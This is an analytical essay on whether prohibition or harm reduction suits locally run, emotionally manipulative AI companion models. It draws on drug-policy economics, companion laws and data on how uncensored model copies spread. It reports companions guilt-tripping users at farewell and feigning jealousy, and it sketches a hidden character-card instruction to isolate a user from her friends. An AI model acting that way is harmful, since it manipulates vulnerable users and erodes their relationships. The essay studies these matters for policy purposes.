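# Harm reduction versus prohibition for openly available, emotionally manipulative AI models

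## Open-weight companion models, prohibition and harm reduction

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person treats as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Commercial apps such as Replika and Character.AI each have millions of users, and some people use general-purpose chatbots the same way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) applies the term to any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. A companion model is a language model that someone has trained or set up for this role. A persona model plays a particular character, friendly or not, such as a villain, a drill sergeant or a historical figure.

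Many language models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model writes, and anyone can download, run, copy and alter them. A companion built on such a model is hard to withdraw, because a government order to change a company's app does not affect copies already on people's own computers. Drug policy has dealt with a similar difficulty for about a century, mainly through prohibition, a legal ban backed by penalties, and harm reduction, which tries to make continued use less damaging.

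### Running a companion at home

Someone who wants a companion at home needs a model file, a chat program and a character card. SillyTavern is a free chat program that hobbyists have developed since February 2023. It contains no model, so the user connects it to one that runs either on the same computer or at a company that sells access. For running a model on the same computer, the developers recommend a graphics card with at least 6 GB of memory. The character card is a file of written instructions that set the model's behaviour. People often share cards as ordinary pictures with the text embedded inside. According to SillyTavern's *FAQ*, making a card takes only a name, a description and an opening greeting. SillyTavern's *Character Design* guide says that the description is always in the prompt, the text that the program sends to the model before each reply. A manipulative persona can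 therefore be a page of text added to the prompt of a general-purpose model, with nothing unusual in the model's weights.

Hobbyists build and share their own companion software. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source companion and assistant projects and interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions, six of whom had no earlier programming experience. Several companion projects include a memory and a timer that wakes the model while the user is away. Miru's prompt describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. dylan-heartbeat sends a message to the user's phone unless the model outputs a marker for silence. N.E.K.O's code pauses contact after the user says goodbye. Feng and colleagues did not run the systems, so these findings cover their design, not their behaviour. Still, whoever writes the settings has a large influence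 on how insistent a companion will be, and at home that is the user or a stranger whose files the user has downloaded.

A hosted service runs the model for its customers on its own machines. The company can log the chats, refuse requests, change the model or close an account. It also earns money from use: as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out, many companion apps live on advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which benefit when people stay longer. With a locally run model, the text stays on the user's computer. No company earns from a longer conversation, and none can notice a user in crisis or end the exchange. (A home chat program that sends its text to a paid model is still using a hosted service, whatever it looks like on the screen.)

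Users do not always welcome a company's power to intervene. Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) reported being harmed by stigmatising safety interventions and the sudden loss of a familiar companion, as well as by unsolicited sexual or violent messages. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's underlying model changed, some people felt that the company had all but "silenced" their companions. Running a local copy of a model protects users from that kind of loss.

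### What counts as emotional manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from rational persuasion and coercion, and describes rival accounts of it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Its examples include guilt trips and emotional blackmail, which are close to what worries people about companion models. Emotional manipulation, in this narrower sense, is influence through guilt, fear of loss, jealousy or feigned need rather than through reasons the user could accept.

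Secrecy is not a reliable test for manipulation, since the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is happening. Not every emotional appeal is manipulative either. A graphic warning about smoking appeals to fear, but the danger is real and the fear is proportionate to it. By the same reasoning, warmth is harmless, because a kind greeting doesn't make it harder for the user to leave. Open persuasion, such as an argument that the user should get more sleep, gives her something she can check and reject.

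De Freitas and colleagues give an example of a manipulative reply to a user who says it is time to go: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." The reply evokes a specific emotion just after the user has clearly signalled that they are leaving, and it tries to override that intention. Apps can detect this moment because users announce it. In the three sets of conversations that the researchers searched, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, rising to more than half in the longest exchanges. Knox and colleagues suggest what a well-designed companion might write when a user goes out: "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." This reply is just as affectionate but doesn't pressure the user to stay. Running the model at home removes the commercial motive for pleading but does not stop the model from doing it, since Knox and colleagues also trace possessive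 behaviour to training data full of jealous lovers.

A "toxic partner" that the user has requested is a different matter. Character.AI has offered a character named "possessive boyfriend", and many people want such characters. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected 5.8 million character descriptions from the site and analysed 2,468 of them. Many of the romantic characters had violence or unequal power built in, much like romantic fiction. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) had also noted this resemblance. A user who picks a jealous character and plays along is no more its victim than the reader of a novel is, because the jealousy is directed at the role she is playing. It becomes manipulation when it targets the user herself, for instance when she steps out of the role to mention dinner with her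 sister and the replies make her feel guilty for going.

This kind of consent has limits. Some users in the study by Kieserman and colleagues complained that characters escalated sex and violence beyond what the users had wanted. Granting a request can also satisfy a passing wish at the expense of a settled one, which Knox and colleagues compare to handing a cigarette to a smoker who craves one but also wants to quit.

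Suppose someone downloads a card for a gentle, attentive listener. Deep in the description, a line instructs the character to sound hurt whenever the user mentions her friends, and to hint that they don't really understand her. The example is invented, but strangers do share cards, the description does accompany every message, and Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user whose companion "prefers I don't date anyone else but him". If the user had put the same line in her own card, for a story she wanted, she would have requested that character. Here she asked only for a listener. She could open the card in SillyTavern and read the line, but she would never learn of it from the conversation alone, because each reply could pass for tenderness.

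People who agree on all three cases may still disagree about what is wrong with them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes process harm, the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the attempt succeeds. Anyone who cares mainly about process harm can favour a ban without evidence of damage, whereas the case for harm reduction depends on that evidence because it is based on outcomes.

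### What each policy aims at

Prohibition can apply to making, distributing, possessing or using a thing, and a law may punish sellers but not users. MacCoun, Reuter and Schelling (1996), in *Assessing alternative drug control regimes*, complained that the drug debate focuses on the extremes, although many regimes lie between harsh prohibition and sweeping legalisation.

Harm reduction developed in the 1980s, when HIV was spreading among people who injected drugs. Its standard example is needle exchange, which supplies sterile equipment without asking anyone to stop injecting. The International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2010) defines it as policies that aim primarily to reduce the adverse consequences of drug use "without necessarily reducing drug consumption", and describes it as complementing prevention. *What is Harm Reduction?* by the charity Harm Reduction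 International also counts drug laws themselves as a source of harm.

The name describes an intention, and an intention can fail. A chapter on tobacco policy, the National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, makes this point with some care: a measure is harm-reducing in the sense that matters only if total damage falls, and on that test a policy of pure abstinence might turn out to be the harm-reducing one. The chapter takes its arithmetic from the drug-policy scholars Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter:

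Total harm = harm per use × amount of use per user × number of users

Many arguments are confused because they treat one factor in total harm as the whole. MacCoun's *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) gives a separate strategy for each factor: discourage people from starting, encourage users to cut down, or make each occasion less damaging. These strategies can be combined, but they can also work against one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety measure makes each hour with a companion 30 per cent less harmful, and the number of users then rises by half because companions now seem safe. If hours per user stay the same, each user comes to less harm, but total harm rises by 5 per cent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). With similarly invented figures, a ban that halves the number of users but doubles the harm to those who remain leaves total harm unchanged. The National Academies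 chapter treats the size of such responses as a question to be settled by evidence in each field, and cautions against applying one field's answer to another.

The total also doesn't show who is harmed. The same chapter lists users, their partners and children, strangers and taxpayers as possible victims. Harm reduction developed mainly with users in mind. The term at first covered only measures for people who continued to take drugs, even though preventing HIV in one person also protects others. The interests of users and bystanders can differ. In research on air bags that the chapter cites, car deaths fell by 13.8 to 26.1 per cent overall, while deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car rose.

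The person most directly at risk from a companion model is usually its user. A friend is also harmed if the user drops her to placate a companion that acts jealous, and Knox and colleagues add possible effects on society at large. The hardest case for harm reduction is a person who uses a persona model against somebody else, perhaps to win a stranger's trust before a fraud. Safer-use advice relies on the user's wish to stay unharmed, but the fraudster is not the one at risk, so fraud law can do more for the victim.

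### Positions in the debate

Most of the public argument concerns hosted services and children. Those who want unsafe products kept off the market put the burden of proof on the seller. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) notes that American regulators require trials before a drug or medical device goes on sale but require almost nothing of information technology, and it would bar minors from using companions for that reason. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) describes such bans as recalls, like those for cars and medicines, that would set a minimum safety standard for every company. The consumer group Public Citizen calls the products experimental and unsafe in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026). A letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*,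 argues that these products make money through dependence, so nobody should expect a patch to remove it.

*Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that bans would deprive users of advice, practice at social skills and support at any hour. It adds that age checks would compromise adults' privacy and that loose definitions would extend bans to ordinary assistants. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute cites thirty Replika users who credited the app with stopping them from attempting suicide. She concedes that these are anecdotes, as are many of the stories on the other side. For open-weight models, the most important objection is displacement, the move of users from a restricted source to another one. A person shut out of a moderated app might set up an unmoderated model at home, but this prediction needs to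 be tested against evidence.

A third group wants public-health tools short of a general ban, although the "public-health" label is contested, since Brookings uses it to argue for bans. *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, draws on experience with gambling and accepts age limits only alongside better design, transparency and access to mental-health care. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* recommends laws that target design features rather than content and leave room for users' preferences. An article by two Harvard authors in Issues in Science and Technology proposes that services require minors to choose the chatbot's role at the start of a conversation and lock that role for the rest of it.

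Recalls, parental controls and role locks all need a provider to carry them out. An adult who runs a model locally has no provider, so most of this debate does not apply to them.

### Why drugs, and the obvious doubt

Illegal drugs provide the longest record of bans on things that people want, can get privately and have no reason to report. Some companion users also describe their habit as compulsive. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, found reports of harms that resembled signs of behavioural addiction and varied with the companion's role. The posts were self-selected, so they cannot show how common these harms are.

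Unlike a drug, a conversation affects people through how they interpret it, and *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of an online companion community, suggests that the same system can help one person and harm another. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that companion apps may not rely on the usual mechanisms of addiction, but argue that making users feel guilty about leaving has a similar result, keeping them there longer than they intended. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) rejects the "online addiction" narrative altogether. Huddleston objects that chatbots involve expression, so banning them raises free speech questions that banning heroin does not.

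Findings that rest on pharmacology, such as those on overdose, are less likely to apply to open-weight companion models than findings about how suppliers and users respond to a ban. Each finding applies only if its own conditions are met. Needle exchange, for example, prevents infections that spread through shared needles, and a companion model on a home computer has no obvious equivalent of the needle.

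## Whether a ban can reach locally run models

A law can apply when someone trains a companion model, publishes its weights, hosts the files on a website, offers the model as a service, keeps a copy, or talks to it in private. By late 2026, China and a dozen American states had passed laws on AI companions, and nearly all of their provisions apply to companies that offer a service. Few laws cover the other five activities, and most of those have a purpose other than regulating companions.

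### Laws on companion services

New York's S9051B is among the strictest of these laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Press accounts summarise it in different ways, but the bill itself, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features":

- output suggesting that the chatbot is a human being or human character, is alive, or has human emotions;
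- output implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
- output framed as the chatbot's own opinions or as emotional appeals, even if the user asked for it;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct reply;
- use of health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
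- deception of minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature;
- any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, as the attorney general may specify by regulation;
- output that promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or the unlawful use or abuse of drugs or alcohol;
- encouragement to keep the conversations secret, to withdraw from other people, or to avoid seeking help;
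- output that puts user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails;
- sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The law covers far more than emotional manipulation. It restricts a plea such as "Please don't leave" because that is an emotional appeal, but it may also restrict the healthy goodbye that Knox and colleagues recommend, because "I'll be here when you get back" could imply a personal relationship. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says that several of the categories are broad or undefined and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

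To protect minors, the law allows a company to offer these features only to users whose age it has checked and whom it does not know to be under 18. A user's statement that she is an adult does not count as a check. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

All these duties fall on the "operator", which the bill defines as any person or business that provides a companion to a user. Someone who runs a model on her own computer has no operator except perhaps herself, and the bill's definition of a protected user excludes anyone acting as an operator. On a literal reading, a father who sets up a home companion for his daughter is also an operator and is prohibited from giving her one that flatters her, but the attorney general would probably struggle to detect the violation.

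It is harder to say whether the bill covers someone who publishes only one part of a companion. The bill restricts systems that have a natural-language interface and give ongoing, adaptive responses. A file of model weights has no interface, and a chat program such as SillyTavern contains no model, so the publisher of either could argue that it is only a component. No court has considered this argument because the law is not yet in force.

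Other states' laws are less strict, but they also apply to providers. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws that states had passed by 1 September 2026, before Hochul signed S9051B. An earlier New York law and those of California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. Most of these protections apply when a provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, but nobody is in a position to know this when the model runs locally.

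Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. With the right character card, a general-purpose model is capable of almost any text interaction, so hardly any open-weight model could pass that test. But the duty falls on whoever offers the companion to the minor, who may be the minor if the model runs at home.

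China's rules address emotional manipulation more directly, and they also protect adults. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the measures, which five government bodies issued in April and took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships, nor may they use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them, which directly addresses the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues documented. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors.

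The measures apply to services offered to the public within China. Latham & Watkins concludes that they probably don't cover foreign providers or services for internal use or research. A person who runs a downloaded model for herself offers nothing to the public. Fines are modest, starting at 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) and capped at 200,000 yuan even when someone has been harmed, although the authorities can also order a service to close. App stores must also check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. A similar duty could in principle apply to websites that host model files.

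Some critics of the current laws want them to go further. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) examined the rules in Australia, New York and California, along with OpenAI's own policies, and sorted the measures into three groups: access limits and content filters, measures against unhealthy relationships, and procedures for holding providers to account. They argue that even all three together would be too little, because providers increasingly control intimacy on a large scale, and they propose a general duty of care. That duty would not cover a locally run companion with no company behind it, but part of the reason for the duty, the provider's control, would also be absent.

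### Laws on training, publishing and possession

The European Union's AI Act covers more of the steps between developer and user. In its 2024 text, Article 5 bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that employs purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from this ban, so releasing a manipulative companion for free does not exempt it. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from its duties for those who deploy AI systems.

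So European law can apply to the publisher of a manipulative companion, but not to the private user. It may be of limited use even against the publisher. A regulator would have to show significant harm, and one guilt-laden goodbye is unlikely to qualify. And if the manipulation comes from a character card, the developer of the underlying model has published nothing manipulative. Fraser and colleagues write that companions were a "low-risk" application under the Act, subject only to basic transparency duties.

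A Tennessee bill proposed to intervene at the earliest point by making it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to act as a companion. Tobey and colleagues do not include Tennessee in their list of twelve states with companion laws in September 2026. They mention it only among states with separate laws on chatbots that offer, or appear to offer, mental-health care.

A law could require developers to try to leave harmful material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describes such filtering as one of the more robust protections for open-weight models. But the evidence it reviews suggests that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Making someone feel guilty for leaving looks like a simple ability because it needs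 no specialist knowledge. Filtering out every depiction of a jealous lover would also mean discarding a good part of the world's fiction. A law could still forbid deliberately training a model to be possessive, but it could not ensure that ordinary models are unable to act that way.

Drug laws often ban possession, and there is a precedent for doing the same with AI. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of possessing an AI tool made to produce child sexual abuse images. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common AI tools for making such images. The offence applies whether or not a provider is involved, and police who seize a computer for another reason can charge its owner with possessing the tool.

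This kind of offence suits companion models poorly. An image tool made to produce child abuse material has one purpose, and that material is already illegal to own. The model behind a possessive companion may be the same file that another person uses to draft letters. A possession law would therefore have to cover either general-purpose models, which millions of people use for other things, or character cards, which are short pieces of writing. None of the companion laws described here penalises an adult for keeping a companion at home or talking to it. Enforcing such a penalty would mean searching private computers for conversations that nobody has complained about.

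### Recalling a file that people have copied

In her Brookings brief, Gaia Bernstein describes companion bans as recalls. She argues that no company will be the first to make its companion less absorbing, because it would lose users to competitors. The power to order a recall changes that incentive for all companies at once. Bernstein notes that most recalls of cars and medicines are voluntary in practice, because the existence of the power is enough to make companies test more carefully. She regards approval before sale as the proper long-term rule but recall as more urgent, because approval governs only new products and many companions are already in use. Under a recall, companies would have to withdraw their products from minors, redesign them, and prove them safe before bringing them back.

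A recall could work better for a hosted AI companion than it does for cars. Car owners have to read the recall letter and drive to a garage, and some never do. A companion's provider can replace the model overnight, and every user gets the new version at the next login.

The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw the file and publish a corrected one, and a host can delete the page, but neither step changes copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies do not wear out, anyone who has one can make more, and nobody has a list of their owners. Even an order to destroy an algorithm, which New York's law allows, would bind only the parties to the case. Owners may not cooperate either. Drivers generally want a faulty air bag fixed, but some people run an AI companion at home so that no company can change it.

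Under Bernstein's definition, a law is not a recall if it lets minors use companions with a parent's consent, because some minors would still have access. By that standard, withdrawing a published model is not a recall either, because everyone who has a copy keeps it.

The incentive may remain, though, because a developer that faces penalties for a harmful model and knows it can never get the file back has a strong reason to test before publishing. For open-weight models, approval before release would have to do most of what Bernstein expects recall to do. She wants regulators to judge software by its effect on health, whatever its maker intended, so a general-purpose model would need approval if enough people used it for companionship. That would be difficult, because the regulator would have to assess how the model behaves with any character card that anyone might later write.

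### How copies spread

The best evidence on copying concerns a related kind of model, one whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a search for these altered models on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The search produced 17,727 candidates. A language model classified 3,471 of them as original altered models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary home computers. The rest were mostly false hits.

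Each original has an average of 2.4 copies, unevenly spread. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. The people who alter models are largely different from those who copy them. The researchers found at least 1,055 people who altered models and at least 1,011 who copied them, and only 24 per cent of those who altered models also repackaged them. The copiers take whatever is public, without any visible coordination with the producers. If a producer or host deletes a model, copies remain in other people's accounts and on at least one other major site.

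Commercial releases spread in the same way. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned an altered model for its own service, and hobbyists made 73 copies of it. A regulator could fine the company or close the service, but the copies would remain. Producers also keep publishing new models, with about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month after new software made the work much easier.

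In the one real removal, an account responsible for 936 of the copies disappeared from Hugging Face, with all its models, after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs state that the models persist as copies elsewhere. This is plausible given how much copying goes on, but they don't say how many were still available after the removal.

### What hosts could do

The same data are somewhat encouraging for regulators, because three accounts made 52 per cent of all the copies. The largest alone made 2,905. Producers are much more scattered, and 61 per cent published only one altered model. Action against a few copiers, or by the website that hosts them, would therefore affect far more of the supply than pursuing producers one at a time. Drug enforcement agencies have tried something comparable by controlling the chemicals that manufacturers need.

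Convenience also seems to matter more than the number of models in existence. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended altered models. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models, and coincided with the growth of a service that makes installing a model very easy. That timing is only weak evidence that easier installation caused the rise. Still, if people mostly use whatever is easiest to install, a host can reduce use without making anything unavailable. It could leave certain models out of its search results, ask for proof of age before a download, or decline to carry repackaged versions. These measures might deter someone who was merely curious, though a determined user would get round them in an evening.

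How long the effect would last is uncertain. 10a Labs attribute the concentration to the amount of work the biggest copiers can handle, as they have semi-automated systems and some take requests from the public. Other people could build such systems, and about a thousand smaller accounts already do the same work. Closing an account can also remove many harmless models. One of the three largest copiers had converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, of which only 364 were in the count.

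The count covers only one website for models and one for code, and leaves out Chinese platforms, private collections and direct downloads. No human checked the language model's sorting, and the totals are of web pages, so the same weights may be counted twice. An earlier study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cite, found 8,608 altered models in 2025, with the top 5 per cent of producers responsible for 60 per cent of them. Production therefore looks more concentrated than the number of one-time publishers suggests.

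More importantly, these are counts of files rather than users. Of the 1,643 software projects, the researchers classed 76 as sexual role-play and 16 as sexual storytelling, while 37 per cent were general-purpose chatbots. These figures do not show what share of people use open-weight models for companionship, because one popular project can have more users than a hundred obscure ones, and some general-purpose chatbots may also serve as companions.

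A model without safeguards may not be manipulative at all. Safeguards of this kind make a model refuse certain requests, but usually not a request to play a jealous girlfriend, so a model that still has them can make its user feel guilty for going out to dinner. A host that removed all 11,635 originals and copies would have made it harder to get help with fraud or malware, but might have done very little about emotional manipulation.

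For that, hosts would also have to check the character cards, which are harder to suppress than weights. A model file usually runs to several gigabytes, so most people need a website to get it from, but a card fits in an email, and a user who can't find the one she wants can write it herself. However, anyone can read a card, so a site that shares cards could search each new one for instructions to sound hurt when the user mentions her friends. Nobody can find such instructions by looking at a model's weights. The search would also flag cards for people who want a jealous character in a story. A label on the card would tell both kinds of user what they were downloading and leave the choice to them.

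## When a ban lowers total harm

A ban can reduce harm even if some copies of a model remain available, because many people will not look for them. It can also increase harm if the people who do look end up with something worse than they had before. Whether total harm falls depends on how much harm each group suffers.

### How use and harm come apart

In MacCoun and Reuter's formula, total harm is the number of users times the amount each uses times the harm per use. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, apply it to each type of harm and add up the results. They mention trade-offs between the number of users and the harm per use, and also one that involves the amount used, since persuading heavy drinkers to drink less may discourage them from stopping.

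American cocaine figures show how far the factors can diverge. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) compares a household survey with hospital records. The number of people reporting cocaine use in the survey fell sharply, while emergency-room mentions of cocaine rose sharply over the same period. Fewer than 4 per cent of past-year users in the 1991 survey had sought emergency help for their drug use, so the small group at serious risk could grow while the much larger group of casual users shrank.

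Total harm can also fall as a product gets more dangerous, if the danger deters enough people from using it. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, point out that cyanide is worse than alcohol for anyone who takes it, but alcohol is a much larger problem for society. They argue that a government should compare the same product with and without a ban, rather than ban the products ranked most harmful. By that reasoning, deciding whether to ban a possessive companion requires knowing what its users would do after a ban, as well as whether it is worse than a gentle one.

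### A break-even rule

Let the harm that would occur without a ban equal 1, and divide it according to what people do once the ban is in force:

- q is the share of harm carried by people who quit, or who would have started and now don't;
- s is the share carried by people who stay with the same source;
- d is the share carried by people who move to another source, which is k times as harmful to them.

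The three shares add up to 1. If quitting removes all of the quitters' harm and nothing changes for those who stay, the total after the ban is:

Harm after the ban = s + kd

This is less than 1 only if d(k − 1) is less than q, meaning that the extra harm to the people who move is smaller than the harm that the quitters avoid. The break-even value of k is 1 + q/d.

If q is 0.3, s is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the break-even k is 2.5. If the new source is twice as harmful as the old one, total harm falls to 0.9. If it is three times as harmful, total harm rises to 1.1, even though people who quit accounted for more of the original harm than people who moved.

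For a companion model, k covers everything that changes for a person who moves from the app to a home model, including how long she talks. If the home model is no more manipulative than the app but she spends twice as many equally harmful hours with it, k is 2. But k can also be below 1, since no company profits from keeping her on a home model. In that case moving reduces the harm to her, so displacement cannot make a ban on the app fail.

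Tobacco researchers use a similar rule for safer products. *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* calculates how many more people would have to use a less dangerous product before it did as much damage as the original. If the product is 90 per cent less dangerous, ten times as many people would have to use it.

The rule leaves out the harm and expense the ban itself causes, as well as what users lose when they give up something they valued. MacCoun and Martin cite an earlier list of nearly fifty kinds of drug-related harm, more than half of which came mainly from the drug's illegal status or from enforcement of the law. In the example with a k of 2, the ban saves a tenth of the original harm, so enforcement costs of that size would cancel the gain. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) show in *The Market for Illegal Goods* that cutting production further through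 enforcement costs society more when buyers or sellers respond less to price. A tax can sometimes reduce output by more than the best level of enforcement would. A paid companion app could be taxed, but not a free download, since it has no price.

### Shares of harm, not heads

It is tempting to put numbers of people into the rule, because they are easier to find than shares of harm. The result can be badly wrong. Suppose that 60 per cent of users quit after a ban, 30 per cent stay and 10 per cent move to a source twice as harmful, but that the few who move were the worst affected from the start:

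| What users do | Share of users | Share of harm before | Harm after, if k = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quit | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Stay | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Move | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 110% |

Six users quit for every one who moves, but total harm still rises by 10 per cent. Anyone who used the shares of users instead would calculate that harm had fallen by half and that the ban would reduce harm if k were below 7, whereas the true break-even value is 1.75.

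The figures are invented, but drug use often follows this pattern. MacCoun and Martin describe a distribution in which most users take little and a small minority take a great deal, which concentrates harm among the heaviest users. They cite research that used this pattern to explain why the harm from cocaine stayed high while the number of users fell. The heaviest users are also the least likely to quit. *Harm Reduction* (Cawley and Dragone, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which past use of an addictive product increases the desire for more, and light users quit more readily than heavy ones.

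Harm is not always so concentrated. Research cited by the National Academies attributes almost half of the damage from alcohol to light drinkers, who each run only a small or moderate risk but are very numerous. If the harm from companion models is spread in a similar way, a ban that deters casual users could prevent a large share of it. But the same ban could prevent little harm if most of it falls on heavy users, as with cocaine, even if surveys showed that far fewer people were using the models.

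### Where people move, and when

The calculations so far assume that all the movers go to the same place. But a law against manipulative features leaves gentler companions on the market, and some users will switch to those. In the example where q is 0.3 and s is 0.5, if a home model is three times as harmful as the banned app and everyone who moves goes to a home model, total harm rises to 1.1. If people who account for half of the movers' harm instead choose a legal companion that is half as harmful as the app, the total is 0.85 (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.5). The quality of the legal alternative can therefore determine whether a ban lowers total harm, and a law so strict that no legal companion is worth using would lose this advantage.

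A milder product can also increase harm. Cawley and Dragone modelled the arrival of a less harmful substitute, such as e-cigarettes for smokers, and found that the outcome depends on how enjoyable and addictive it is and how readily users accept it in place of the original. If the substitute is mildly addictive, existing users who adopt it end up better off. If it is moderately addictive, they use less of the original, but their health gets worse overall because the substitute does damage of its own. If it is highly addictive, they use more of both products. People who used neither product before are always worse off if they take up the substitute. Early results may mislead, because use of the original can rise at first and fall later.

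The shares also depend on when a ban begins. Caulkins and colleagues argue that it is much easier to maintain a ban on something few people use than to impose one on something already popular, partly because a larger market lowers each person's risk of arrest. Timing also matters for harm reduction. *When in a drug epidemic should the policy objective switch*, another modelling study, found that harm reduction may always have been effective for drug injection in Australia, but may not have been for cocaine use in the United States in the past. In some circumstances, making use safer could tip an epidemic towards a lasting high level of use. Companion apps already have millions of users, so a ban on them would come late. Locally run companions may still be at an earlier stage, but the number of model files online is not enough to confirm that.

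### The iron law of prohibition

Many critics of drug prohibition believe that k is almost bound to be large, because enforcement makes drugs stronger. Richard Cowan called this the "iron law of prohibition" in a 1986 National Review article explaining the arrival of crack cocaine. The economist Mark Thornton presented a scholarly version in *Potency of Illegal Drugs* (1998), which predicts that prohibition will make dangerous drugs more potent and more deadly. Researchers still use the idea. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* calls the replacement of heroin by fentanyl in British Columbia a prime example.

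The reasoning comes from the Alchian–Allen effect, which two economists described in a 1964 textbook. Suppose good coffee costs $3 a pound and ordinary coffee costs $1.50. A buyer who chooses a pound of good coffee gives up two pounds of ordinary coffee. A shipping charge of $1 a pound on both raises the prices to $4 and $2.50, so the buyer now gives up only 1.6 pounds. Both coffees cost more, but the good coffee is cheaper relative to the ordinary kind than it was before, so it should make up a larger share of what people buy.

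In Mises Wire's *Want to Make Drugs Less Lethal?*, Thornton explains that the risk of getting caught with an illegal drug works like a transport cost. It applies to both the weak and strong versions, which makes the strong one relatively cheaper. In *The Economics of Prohibition*, a review of Thornton's book of the same name, Henderson compares this risk to an equal tax on each unit of beer and whiskey. He accepts the theory but faults Thornton's evidence from the 1920s because it compares spending on beer and spirits rather than the quantities sold.

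The effect does not follow from the ordinary law of demand, because buyers can also switch to other things altogether. Borcherding and Silberberg, in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, derived the conditions under which it should appear. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts bought of the better and the ordinary product, p₁ and p₂ their prices, and t the charge added to each unit. Let ε₁₂ be the percentage change in demand for product 1 when the price of product 2 rises by 1 per cent, and so on, with everything else that people buy counted as product 3. Then:

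Change in x₁/x₂ as t rises = (x₁/x₂) × [(ε₁₁ − ε₂₁)(1/p₁ − 1/p₂) + (ε₂₃ − ε₁₃)/p₂]

The first part of the bracket is positive whenever the two products are substitutes and the better one costs more. The second part, which concerns everything else, can be positive or negative, but it should be small if the products are close substitutes. The result also assumes that buyers' real income does not fall, since a fall can change their choices in ways the theory does not predict.

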